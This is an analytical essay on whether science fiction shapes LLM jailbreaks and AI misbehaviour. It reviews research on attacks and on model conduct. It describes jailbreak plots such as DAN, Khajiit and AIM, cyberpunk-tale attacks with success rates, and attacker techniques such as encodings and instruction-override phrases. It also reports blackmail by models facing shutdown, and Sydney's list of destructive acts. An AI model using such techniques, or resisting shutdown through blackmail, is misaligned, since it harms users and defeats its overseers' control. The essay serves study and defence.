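Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, reads jailbreaks as a literary critic might read short stories. He finds that nearly all the elaborate ones have the same structure:

1. They set up a conflict between a restricted machine and a free one.
2. They explain which side is good and which is evil.
3. They give detailed instructions for how the free machine behaves.
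4. They say when, if ever, it should change back.

The user then adds a request, and so becomes a co-author of the story.

The narrator of these stories is all-knowing and treats the model as ignorant. In one jailbreak, the narrator points out that the model's knowledge stops in 2021, so it has probably never heard of what is being described. The narrator also tells the model that someone has wronged it. In the most developed example, a much-loved AI called Khajiit was free and helped everybody until OpenAI changed its settings, and now it must be freed again for the good of humanity.

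Khajiit's freedom doesn't last long, because it must now obey the user in everything. Keturakis describes this as moving from one slavery to another. Some jailbreaks seem to be written with this difficulty in mind. DAN 7.0, for example, includes the argument that an AI so powerful loses nothing by satisfying a human's whims. The plot therefore reverses the usual science fiction scene in one respect, since the narrator of a jailbreak wants a servant with fewer scruples, whereas Kirk wants Landru to stop ruling people.

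Keturakis also argues that widely known characters work better than obscure ones. Khajiit takes its name from the *Elder Scrolls* video games, which have millions of players and are widely written about online. Another jailbreak uses Bobby Knight, an American basketball coach famous for his temper. Keturakis says it is only about half as effective when translated out of English, but that replacing Knight with someone famous among speakers of the new language restores the effect.

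This is plausible, since a model can imitate a character better if its training text contains many examples of how that character talks. But Keturakis gives no trial counts for the translations, and a translated jailbreak may fail for other reasons. A fairer test would compare a famous character with an invented one by changing only the name in the prompt, without translating it. Khajiit is also an odd example, because nothing in the games connects the name with an AI that ignores its maker's rules.

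His comparison with hypnosis is more useful. In the late 19th century the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim announced that the right words could hypnotise anyone, and some textbooks treated the hypnotised person as a machine that followed instructions. It later emerged that people under hypnosis often described things that had never happened and obeyed partly to avoid disappointing the hypnotist. A jailbroken persona may likewise make up whatever its user seems to want.

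Keturakis reports that in March 2024 a jailbreak written to his formula got ChatGPT to describe in detail how to make a virus that would cause mice to turn people into pencils. No such virus could exist, so the answer was fiction. It shows that ChatGPT played along with the prompt, but not that it would have provided dangerous information.

Keturakis chose a small sample of jailbreaks to illustrate typical features. He took them from two public collections, left out those made of meaningless strings, and relied on the community's ratings of how well they worked. He says this is not a quantitative analysis. The study can establish that the liberation plot exists and what its parts are, but not how common it is or which parts make a jailbreak work.

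There is also little evidence here that particular films or novels inspired the plot. Keturakis notes that liberation from slavery is a common theme in writing about AI generally, and he finds the same fast, dramatic narration in conspiracy theories. Jailbreak writers could have taken the plot from any of these.

### Continuing a story

After a page about a machine that ignores its maker, a model is more likely to continue in that machine's voice than to refuse politely as a company's assistant. Models can learn this pattern from the large amount of fiction in their training data. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

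Keturakis adds that an antagonist tends to appear in a story soon after the protagonist, and that a small change is enough to turn a character into its opposite. He thinks this makes it easy to turn a well-behaved assistant into its evil twin. The idea fits DAN, but close reading can't show that a model works this way.

The best-known general account is *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that one can say the character knows or wants something without saying so of the underlying model. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a model may not have settled on one, so if the user regenerates the final answer, the model can name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In this account, the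 helpful assistant is also a character, the one that training makes the model usually play.

Later research, several results of which are reviewed in *Story Imprinting* (2026), has looked for these characters inside the models. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and change when prompts or training change the trait. Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped many human and nonhuman roles and found that the default assistant was close to helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues (2026) proposed that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one as the assistant.

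An experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows how behaviour can attach to a character. The researchers trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people giving advice. The adviser was helpful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, one kind of adviser started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also swapped the two topics, in case one was easier to learn. They then told the trained model not to do something in ordinary conversations.

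In its default assistant role, the model showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10 per cent. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive adviser's habit became the more common one. The model had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared. In a related test with a sarcastic adviser who wrote lists and ended in French, the adviser's habit generally became more frequent as the system prompt included more of these features.

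If a model's refusals also depend partly on its assistant character, replacing that character should weaken them, which would explain why DAN worked. But the experiment measured bees and crows, not refusals, and it changed the character through the system prompt, which DAN's users couldn't edit. Refusal training may also cover many characters, particularly after developers have seen a few thousand jailbreaks.

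*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) discusses evidence that models play characters steadily less faithfully as the characters become more villainous. It attributes this to training text in which most stories end well. Safety training seems a simpler explanation, since novels contain many convincing villains. In either case, an attacker who asks a model to play a villain may get a rather mild one.

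### Cyberpunk folktales

A more recent attack uses fiction without asking the model to take on a role. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories containing harmful material and asked models to analyse each one using the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp's method.

Propp argued that Russian folktales share a fixed sequence of 31 functions, such as a villain causing harm or a hero receiving a magical object, even though their characters vary. A wizard in one tale and a talking animal in another may both give the hero the same kind of help. To analyse a story this way, a model has to identify what fills each function, and in these stories part of the answer was something it should have refused to explain.

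Cyberpunk also reverses the usual rules, because its heroes live under a megacorporation or an oppressive regime and forbidden knowledge frees them. Bisconti and colleagues point out that hidden archives and underground networks give a cyberpunk story a natural reason to go into technical detail. The model's role is respectable, since it is only doing literary analysis. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the unusual form is a case of mismatched generalisation, and the harmless-looking task creates competing objectives.

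The researchers tested 26 models from nine companies, giving each a single message with no follow-up. They report an average attack success rate of 71.3 per cent. The results varied a lot between companies:

| Company or model family | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 91.2 |
| Llama | 91.2 |
| Google | 86.7 |
| Mistral AI | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek | 79.9 |
| Moonshot AI | 77.8 |
| xAI | 52.5 |
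| OpenAI | 50.0 |
| Anthropic | 47.5 |

The attack's success rate ranged from 33 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent against Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. Model size made little difference. The attack worked best for harmful manipulation (95 per cent) and cyberattacks (90 per cent), and less well for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (52 per cent) and for helping an AI escape control (46 per cent). In an earlier study, the same team rewrote harmful requests as poems and succeeded 62 per cent of the time across 25 of these models.

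The paper is unclear about which prompts the 71.3 per cent average covers. It describes its results for individual models as covering all 40 tales, but its breakdowns by company and by type of harm as covering only the ten best-performing prompts. Both give the same overall figure, so one description is presumably wrong. If the figure covers only the ten best, it overstates how often a typical tale works.

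The study also didn't test plain versions of the same requests, although one of the paper's hypotheses is that the tales would work better than plain requests. Some of these models might have answered some of the requests without the tale. The graders also marked any answer with usable harmful instructions as unsafe, regardless of how much the model had added. If an attacker has already put a procedure into the story, a model that repeats it has broken its rules but may not have told the attacker much.

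Despite these problems, the results strongly suggest that models were still vulnerable to fictional framing in late 2025. Bisconti and colleagues also say they chose cyberpunk for its conventions, so their attack, unlike DAN, is a documented case of science fiction being used to design an attack. However, they borrowed the genre's setting rather than a scene in which a human outwits a computer.

### Sydney

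Science fiction could also affect these encounters by shaping the machine. People began to suspect this in February 2023, when *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney.

*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) closely analyses the transcript of Roose's conversation with Sydney. Roose repeatedly told Sydney that he was its friend and that it was healthy to explore hidden urges. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the side of themselves that people hide. This invited Sydney to play a second character, which Roose presented as already there. Sydney eventually described hacking into other systems, spreading misinformation and stealing nuclear codes. Twice the software deleted a list of destructive acts, and Roose pressed for more.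 Sydney responded angrily, accepted an apology, and later declared that it loved him.

Some commentators thought Sydney was following a script. The columnist Ezra Klein suggested that Roose had wanted something like an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, and that the system had predicted this and produced one. Another writer called Sydney's list of destructive urges a familiar summary of the harms people attribute to AI, especially in science fiction.

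Jones and colleagues attribute much of Sydney's behavior to the conversation itself. Roose asked for secrets and intimacy but ignored Sydney's questions about him. When the software deleted a message, he kept pressing the subject. People who treat each other this way usually end up arguing. Sydney's declaration of love was sudden, but it offered Roose the secret and the show of intimacy he had been asking for. Sydney also reused Roose's phrases to contradict him, as people do in quarrels.

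These explanations are compatible. Stories about dangerous computers could easily explain why Sydney mentioned nuclear codes, while Roose's behaviour better explains the anger and its timing. But the transcript can't show what Sydney would have said if its training text had contained no science fiction. Testing that would require training a model without science fiction.

### Training a model without HAL

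Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including passages about evil machines such as HAL, which affected about 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1 per cent of artificial documents showing AIs behaving either badly or well in situations where lying, seizing power or avoiding shutdown would be tempting.

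They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what the AI's developers intended). Some scenarios came from articles and had matching artificial documents in the training text. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows the same models after further training as chatbots, with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

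| Training text about AI | Articles | Textbooks | Articles, after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

Text about AI in the training data clearly affected how these models answered. Removing that text lowered the rate of misaligned choices, and adding examples of AI behaving well lowered the rate much further, even on the scenarios without matching documents. These examples still had a large effect after chatbot training.

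The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. With two options, guessing would produce 50 per cent misaligned choices, so the rise from 44.7 to 50.8 could partly reflect more random answers. The rise also didn't carry over to the textbook scenarios. After chatbot training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only at the end, the harm was large and persisted after chatbot training.

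None of this isolates the effect of science fiction, because the removed text and the artificial documents both included research papers and news as well as stories. Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories by themselves, and both were much less effective than the documents about specific dilemmas. One set consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. The other featured a virtuous character defined by a list of principles.

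Fiction may have done badly because most of a story is about something other than the AI's decisions, or because a small model can't connect Huckleberry Finn's raft to a question about seizing power. The successful documents also closely resembled the test. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, the researchers trained only one copy of each, and the test measured multiple-choice answers rather than actions. The experiment supports the general claim that writing about AI influences AI, but it is weak evidence that fiction makes AI behave badly.

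### Blackmail and better stories

Anthropic has at least partly blamed portrayals of AI as evil for Claude's blackmail attempts. In 2025 the company tested models in invented situations where they faced replacement or shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers. Earlier Claude models did so in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

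In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). Its technical post said more specifically that the model had most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction stories, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Anthropic then trained its models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. It says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests.

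The improvement is impressive, but it doesn't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories could help even if bad stories had nothing to do with the problem, and Anthropic also changed other things between model generations. To show that science fiction was responsible, the company would need to train a model without it and see whether the blackmail disappeared. Tice and colleagues' experiment comes closest to that, but with much smaller models and a much simpler test.

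Anthropic's researchers also "remain uncertain about what exactly is required" for the new stories to help, according to IFLScience. They suspected that portraying psychological health was important, so some of the stories showed characters setting boundaries or handling difficult conversations. The article says the stories didn't completely remove the wider problem.

Anthropic had success with stories, but the story sets that Tice and colleagues tried gave poor results. The most likely reason is that the stories were different. Anthropic wrote its stories to show the kind of decisions it wanted Claude to make, while a story that gives Huckleberry Finn an AI companion seldom shows the AI deciding whether to resist being shut down. Anthropic's models were also larger and better able to apply a story to an unfamiliar case.

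Another objection is that the blackmail scenario resembled the standard premise of stories about rogue AI, as The Next Web observes. A model might recognise the premise and continue the plot, in which case a high rate of blackmail partly measures how well the test imitates fiction. That would still be a concern, because a model with access to a real company's email could meet a similar situation and, like Joshua, treat something real as part of a game.

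### Human characters

Stories may influence a model even if they don't contain an AI. In another experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking became rude, and the adviser responded with subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations.

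Even a character's unspoken preferences carried over to the model. In one set of stories, an adviser gave good help with spreadsheets while the narration hinted through body language that they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained on neutral stories and 66 per cent for one trained on stories whose narration suggested that the adviser enjoyed spreadsheets.

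In early tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans. Whether the character behaved like the assistant mattered more, as with the helpful adviser and the bees. This complicates Anthropic's explanation, because a patient, knowledgeable doctor who takes revenge on a rude patient might be as bad an influence as a robot. HAL is courteous and competent for much of the film. If the same pattern holds for fiction about AI, HAL should therefore be a worse influence than a machine that is hostile from its first scene, though nobody seems to have tested this.

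It is hard to say how much of this happens in the training of a commercial model. The stories in these experiments were artificial and repetitive, and they made up most or all of the extra training. Some simple habits survived when the researchers mixed in other material, but the helpful and dismissive advisers' habits transferred much more weakly in a test that mixed the stories into more typical training text.

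Ordinary training text provides some evidence as well. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues estimated which documents had most influenced particular answers from a model. *Story Imprinting* notes that when the assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. That document would have stayed in the training text even if every story about AI had been removed.

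## Where attackers get their ideas

Science fiction can influence language models through their training text, and it may also have given ideas to the people who attack them. The best evidence on this comes from Inie and colleagues, who talked to attackers in the first two months after ChatGPT's release, when people hadn't yet agreed what to call attacking a language model.

### Interviews with 28 attackers

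Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, and published the study in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025. They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks online and asked each to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), several academics, a game designer, an artist and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

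The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, or about 57 minutes per interview. After the first interview, the researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. They marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts with 265 different tags, then used the passages about methods to list 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Inserting a marker that makes a model treat the user's input as finished appears twice in the list, so there are actually 34 techniques.

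The list shows the range of techniques participants tried but not how common each one was. Inie and colleagues mostly avoided counting, reasoning that a technique only one person uses is still a technique. Many participants also borrowed from one another, so the 28 interviews aren't independent records of what people come up with.

### Techniques with and without a counterpart in fiction

On a fairly generous reading, nine of the 34 techniques resemble a scene from science fiction.

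| Technique | What the attacker does | Closest scene |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Claims to be doing the right thing | Kirk tells Landru that it is harming the Body |
| Escalating | Gets the model to accept something small, then asks for more | Kirk gets the M-5 to state his premises one by one |
| Claiming authority | Writes like a professor setting an assignment | Nomad obeys Kirk because it takes him for its creator |
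| Strong-arm attack | Types an order as if from an administrator | Joshua lets Lightman in with Falken's password |
| Opposite world, scenarios | Describes a situation in which the forbidden act would be right | Joshua treats a real missile launch as a move in a game |
| DAN, personas, perspective-shifting | Asks for the answer that a different or unrestricted character would give | A visitor to the factory in *R.U.R.* hopes to free the robots |

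Some of these resemblances are weaker than the names suggest. Reverse psychology usually means urging someone to do the opposite of what you want, but the participant who mentioned it told the model that they were trying to do the right thing. The participant who wrote like a professor wanted more accurate answers and wasn't pretending to be the model's maker. The administrator's order is closer to "The Changeling", but Inie and colleagues class it as prompt injection, along with telling a model to ignore its previous instructions.

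Another seven techniques are borderline: distraction, games, poetry, forum posts, taking over a story already under way, telling the model to ignore its instructions, and "unreal computing". In unreal computing, the model imitates a computer, and the attacker declares that any missing website or program exists. Most of these techniques use fiction or confusion, but not in ways audiences would recognise from a film. Distraction comes closest, since the crew in "I, Mudd" bewilder the androids before they defeat Norman, but one distraction in the interviews was simply a request for a translation.

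The other 18 have no obvious counterpart. Attackers rewrote requests in Base64 or ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They used computer code, tables of numbers, end-of-input markers, and rare tokens that a model processes strangely. They changed the tone, used capitals or synonyms, and supplied examples for the model to continue. To expose prejudice, they asked innocent-sounding questions that hinted at nationality or social status. Some asked the model how they should have phrased the request. Others started a new conversation, raised the setting that makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, or regenerated the answer.

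Regenerating an answer works because the model picks tokens partly at random. If a model complies with a request 5 per cent of the time, an attacker who asks for 20 separate answers has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one that complies.

Someone else might sort a few of the 34 techniques differently, but about half would still have no counterpart among the tropes. None of the techniques is a paradox, although that is the most famous trope. If films had been these attackers' main source, at least one attacker would probably have mentioned trying a paradox. Some may have tried one, received only an explanation of the liar paradox, and forgotten about it. The absence of paradoxes is therefore better evidence about which techniques attackers kept than about which ones they tried first.

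### What the attackers say about their sources

"Science fiction" is one of the 265 tags, so at least one interview passage was about it. Inie and colleagues left the tag in an uncategorised group, along with "sword", "toys" and "Turing machine", and their published account doesn't discuss it. They did put "fiction" and "narrative" among the approaches, because participants used invented situations as a method. Another tag in that group is "godzilla strategies", which is probably an AI safety nickname for using one powerful AI to control another.

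The participants talk much more about each other. One estimated that the whole scene was at most a dozen active people on Twitter, who bounced ideas off one another in a way that was "exactly like improv". Another, who had published a well-known collection of jailbreaks, stressed that other people had invented most of them. Even the professional red teamers in the group drew on what Twitter users were doing. One participant mentioned people who took inspiration from the patterns of religious services.

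Inie and colleagues also collected participants' metaphors. The most common was a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. The second most common was an object that the attacker pushes around or backs into a corner. A few people described the model as a captive or servant, including one who spoke of subjugating it and then asked the researchers not to attach their name to the remark.

Magic was also a prominent metaphor, and participants called the activity alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. The one who explained this vocabulary said it came from Twitter group chats and from a joke that machine learning is more like alchemy than science. For this person, a prompt first had to summon the right thing and then make it obey, hence the study's title, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. This idea is closer to the legend of Michael Scot and his demon than to anything Kirk does. But the metaphor may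 only describe an activity that people learned in some other way, since calling a prompt a spell doesn't tell anyone what to write in it.

One participant answered the question about naming with a picture called *Promptmancer*, in which a helmeted figure with a skull-like face moves glowing shapes without touching them. Inie and colleagues connect the title with divination, but it also resembles *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 cyberpunk novel. Science fiction may at least have influenced how this participant pictured the work.

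Ideas about dangerous AI are easier to see in what attackers asked for than in how they asked. One participant repeatedly tried to get a model to explain how to turn the world into paper clips. This comes from a thought experiment, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about a powerful machine whose only goal is to make more paper clips. The participant began with ordinary questions about making paper clips and gradually increased the quantity, much as salespeople ask for a little more each time.

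None of the people quoted in the study names a film, story or episode as the source of an attack. This is weak evidence against science fiction's influence, because the interviews focused on what people did, why they did it and how they judged the results. The study's research questions did not cover where each idea came from, and people often don't remember.

A blog post from the same period is consistent with this. In *A new AI game*, Willison (2022) challenged readers to get ChatGPT to suggest crimes after it had first refused. He recommended asking what evil characters in a novel might do, or what a truly good character might do in "opposites world". He didn't credit a film or story with either idea, and presented the challenge as a game he had been playing for fun. Inie and colleagues thank Willison by name as a participant, so his post isn't independent evidence.

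The clearest case of attackers deliberately using science fiction is still Bisconti and colleagues' cyberpunk tales.

### Prompts from larger groups

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) covers many more people than the interviews, which were limited to a small circle of enthusiasts. It uses two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers took messages from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training.

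They then identified 35 tactics by hand in a sample of around 200 messages and had GPT-4 search the whole set for these and for new ones. GPT-4 found about 105,000 instances, roughly six per message, and software grouped them by similarity into 5,688 tactics. The 20 largest groups made up a small fraction of the total.

Role play and coded language, which replaces forbidden words with pseudonyms or indirect references, were among the most common themes. Coded language has no counterpart in the tropes, but some of the tactics the researchers found by hand look like science fiction. Users contrasted a good chatbot with an evil one, or told the model that it had just gained its freedom, which is the liberation plot Keturakis describes. Others asked for the answer as a data file or hid the request among irrelevant instructions.

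The role-play result should be discounted somewhat. Many users wanted sexual stories with characters for their own sake, and someone who asks a chatbot to play a flirtatious girlfriend is not necessarily disguising another request. The researchers also defined tactics broadly enough to include asking politely. Their filter removed anything that failed against the small model, so it would have excluded a paradox that only elicited an explanation of logic.

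A collection of prompts that people shared specifically as jailbreaks looks much more like science fiction. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gathered 448 of them from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and dedicated websites. In 218, the user asked the model to simulate another AI, such as one with higher privileges, one that behaves in the opposite way, or one supposedly made by a different developer. Another 141 used role play more generally. Together, the two categories made up 80 per cent of the collection.

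Yu and colleagues' collection of prompts is mostly a record of what people copied and liked, so it doesn't show that hundreds of people had the same idea independently. They kept every variant of well-known prompts such as DAN and discarded prompts with negative votes where a site allowed voting. Many of the DAN variants differed only in the name of the fictional AI and worked about equally well.

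Yu and colleagues also tested which parts of their most effective prompt mattered. It cast the user as Niccolò Machiavelli and the model as an amoral character called AIM. Giving AIM an ordinary name made little difference, and replacing Machiavelli's name lowered the success rate only slightly more. But removing either the description of AIM as evil or the insistence that it never refuse cut the success rate by almost half. This could explain why the names change freely as prompts spread while the basic plot stays the same. It also casts some doubt on Keturakis's view that famous characters make a jailbreak much stronger, although the test covered only one prompt.

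People can also take a script from another genre, such as the dating sim. In early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, a chatbot called Lee Luda became popular in South Korea. It played a female college student, and users posted screenshots of their conversations with it. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reused 609 of these conversations, along with an earlier team's labels for what each user was trying to do. In 300 of them, the user wasn't testing anything. The earlier team labeled 109 of the other 309 as technical tests and 59 as "dating sim / taming".

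A dating sim is a video game in which the player wins a character's affection, usually by choosing the right replies. The people who labelled the conversations made the comparison, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so the users may not have had such games in mind. Still, it makes sense that users would follow a different script with a chatbot presented as a young woman than with one presented as a computer, like Landru in Star Trek.

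### What people try without examples

Yu and colleagues gave 92 people a chatbot and no examples to see what they would come up with by themselves. Everyone had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and the researchers called them novices. The other half, the experts, rated theirs at 6 or above. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story and could make as many attempts as they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

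Of the 46 novices, 39 began with a plain request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and it never worked. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which didn't work either. Many then invented excuses, saying that they were in danger and needed the story to save themselves, or that they wanted an example to learn to recognise fake news. Everyone who used this kind of excuse got at least one detailed answer.

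The experts were more successful overall but less original. Forty-one of them imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing names such as DAN. Yu and colleagues found the novices' prompts more varied and suggest that knowing existing jailbreaks may have narrowed the experts' thinking. This is some of the best available evidence that familiar examples limit what attackers try. But the examples were other jailbreaks, not films, and the experts may have copied them because they expected them to work.

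One suggestion in the survey afterwards closely resembled Susan Calvin's dilemma in "Liar!". The participant proposed making the model choose between two forbidden requests, one far worse than the other, hoping it would answer the milder one as the lesser evil. When the researchers tried this, the model refused both requests, an option that the robot Herbie didn't have in the story.

The study is a limited test of what comes naturally. Almost two thirds of the participants were between 18 and 25, and those who used social media and ChatGPT had probably seen some jailbreaks even if they called themselves novices. A request for fake news also invites particular excuses, because it is easier to think of a respectable reason for wanting a fake story than for wanting a stranger's password.

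*Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a game in which the player wants a password. Aegis, a proud and suspicious AI played by GPT-4o, guards an abandoned nuclear laboratory, and the player must get secrets out of it by pretending to be a missing scientist, Dr Evelyn Smith. The plot has a lot in common with *WarGames*, but the designers chose the impersonation, so the players' willingness to impersonate someone isn't evidence of where they would have got the idea.

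What the 22 players did within that role is more informative. The researchers sorted their messages into 12 tactics, including these:

| Tactic | Players who used it | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Making up personal stories | 19 | 77 |
| Giving direct orders or requests | 20 | 70 |
| Inventing an answer, such as a password | 14 | 66 |
| Pretending to have forgotten | 13 | 24 |
| Bribery | 1 | 3 |

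Players also claimed to be ill or injured, flattered Aegis, and threatened to cut off its power. One reversed roles by demanding that Aegis prove it was really Aegis. The player who tried bribery offered to upgrade Aegis and give it self-awareness. Of these tactics, only the bribe clearly belongs in science fiction, because it wouldn't make sense to offer it to a person.

In interviews, five players connected their tactics with real-life scams or manipulation. One said scammers are kind to elderly people first and steal from them later. Another had exaggerated a threat because people do the same to real chatbots, claiming, for example, that ten grandmothers will explode if the answer is wrong. A third said the stories she made up came from her own experience.

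These answers are rare first-hand evidence of where players got their ideas, but the interviewers had encouraged such answers. Fu and colleagues asked players what real-life situations each scene reminded them of, so someone who was thinking of *WarGames* had little reason to say so. The designers had also instructed Aegis to reveal its secrets in response to thoughtful and strategic persuasion, so the game rewarded players for talking to it like a person.

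The Turing test also shows what people do when they have only words to use against a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which people exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was which. The players were trying to expose the machine rather than make it break a rule, but fiction also often pits a clever human against a disguised computer. In *Blade Runner* (1982), for example, detectives identify artificial humans by asking questions meant to provoke an emotional reaction.

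The questioners made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked whether the other party was human in 19 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Questions about feelings resemble those in *Blade Runner*, but people also ask them when they meet a stranger, and the small talk suggests that most of the questioners were talking as they would to a stranger.

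Few questioners used typical jailbreak phrases or deliberately strange remarks, but those who did were right most often. The strange remarks somewhat resemble the nonsense that Kirk's crew performs for the androids. They may have worked because people and models react to them differently, or because the questioners who thought of them were better judges in other ways. Most questioners used less effective methods, so the methods people think of first may not be the ones that work best.

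### Four explanations

These ideas could have come from at least three sources besides fiction. One is social engineering (deceiving people into giving away information or access) and the wider hacking culture. Another is the ordinary habit of talking to people. Attackers could also arrive at the same techniques by trial and error, if they try many things and share what works. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

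| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Fiction | People try famous moves such as paradoxes even though these fail, and those who know the stories best try them most |
| Social engineering and hacking | People use impersonation, false urgency and technical tricks, especially if they have a background in security |
| Habits of talking to people | Beginners ask, make excuses and appeal for sympathy, and do much the same with a human who has been told not to help |
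| Trial and error | Early attempts vary widely, later ones converge on what works, and the popular techniques change after each repair |

The beginners' methods are well explained by how they usually talk to people. The novices in Yu and colleagues' study asked for what they wanted and then made excuses, as they might with a reluctant person. The players of *Cracking Aegis* told personal stories, and the questioners in the Turing test chatted.

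Hacking explains much of what the enthusiasts did. They compared the model to a fortress, used encodings, and knew that prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases. The evidence for social engineering is harder to interpret, because scammers use ordinary conversational skills. A player who invents an emergency might have learned the tactic from security training, a scammer's phone call, or making excuses at school.

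Trial and error best explains what happened after people began sharing prompts. One interviewee described the approach as "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". OpenAI's fixes and the numbered versions of DAN fit this description, as do the prompts that changed the names but kept the parts that worked. However, trial and error explains only why an idea survived. Somebody still had to think of the first DAN, and they could have got the idea from a film, a role-playing game or a conversation.

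Prompts that ask a model to simulate another AI are the best evidence that attackers borrow from fiction. People don't usually get past a receptionist by asking him to imitate a receptionist who has no rules, so the idea seems to depend on seeing the target as a machine. But it could also come from hacking. Real software often has an administrator or developer mode, and some prompts in Yu and colleagues' collection ask for one. A prompt about a wronged AI that longs for freedom is more likely to come from science fiction.

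These explanations are also hard to separate because fiction draws on the other sources. Scriptwriters know how people argue and how con artists work, and they gave Kirk some of the same methods.

Present evidence suggests that fiction is a minor source of techniques and a more plausible source of characters and goals. The main reason to think it had little influence on techniques is the lack of paradoxes in recorded attacks. This evidence would be stronger if the records included more failed attempts, since attackers may have tried paradoxes that didn't work.

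### How to tell them apart

An experiment could vary one possible source of ideas at a time. Researchers would recruit people who have never tried to jailbreak a chatbot and divide them into three groups. One would watch a hero defeat a computer with a paradox, another a con artist talk his way into an office, and the third something unrelated. Everyone would then try to get a secret out of a chat partner. The partner would always be the same program, but the researchers would tell half of each group that it was a person following written rules. Someone would then classify each participant's first few attempts without knowing which film that participant had seen.

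If people take techniques from fiction, the first group should try more paradoxes, mainly when they believe they are talking to a machine. If people rely on ordinary habits, their attempts should be much the same whether or not they believe this. If people learn social engineering from examples, those who see the con artist should try impersonation more often. Adding a group of security workers could show whether professional experience has the same effect. To test whether people learn by trial and error, experimenters could have the program occasionally give in to one randomly chosen kind of attempt. Participants should then start using that kind more often, whatever they had watched.

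If 5 per cent of people try a paradox after the unrelated film and 15 per cent do after the computer scene, the study would need about 140 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yu and colleagues had 92 people altogether.

A positive result would show that a story can influence what people try, but not that stories did so in 2022. To show that they did, researchers would need to trace each technique to its earliest known version and, before mentioning films, ask whoever posted it where the idea came from. Memories will have faded, and some of the posts have probably disappeared.

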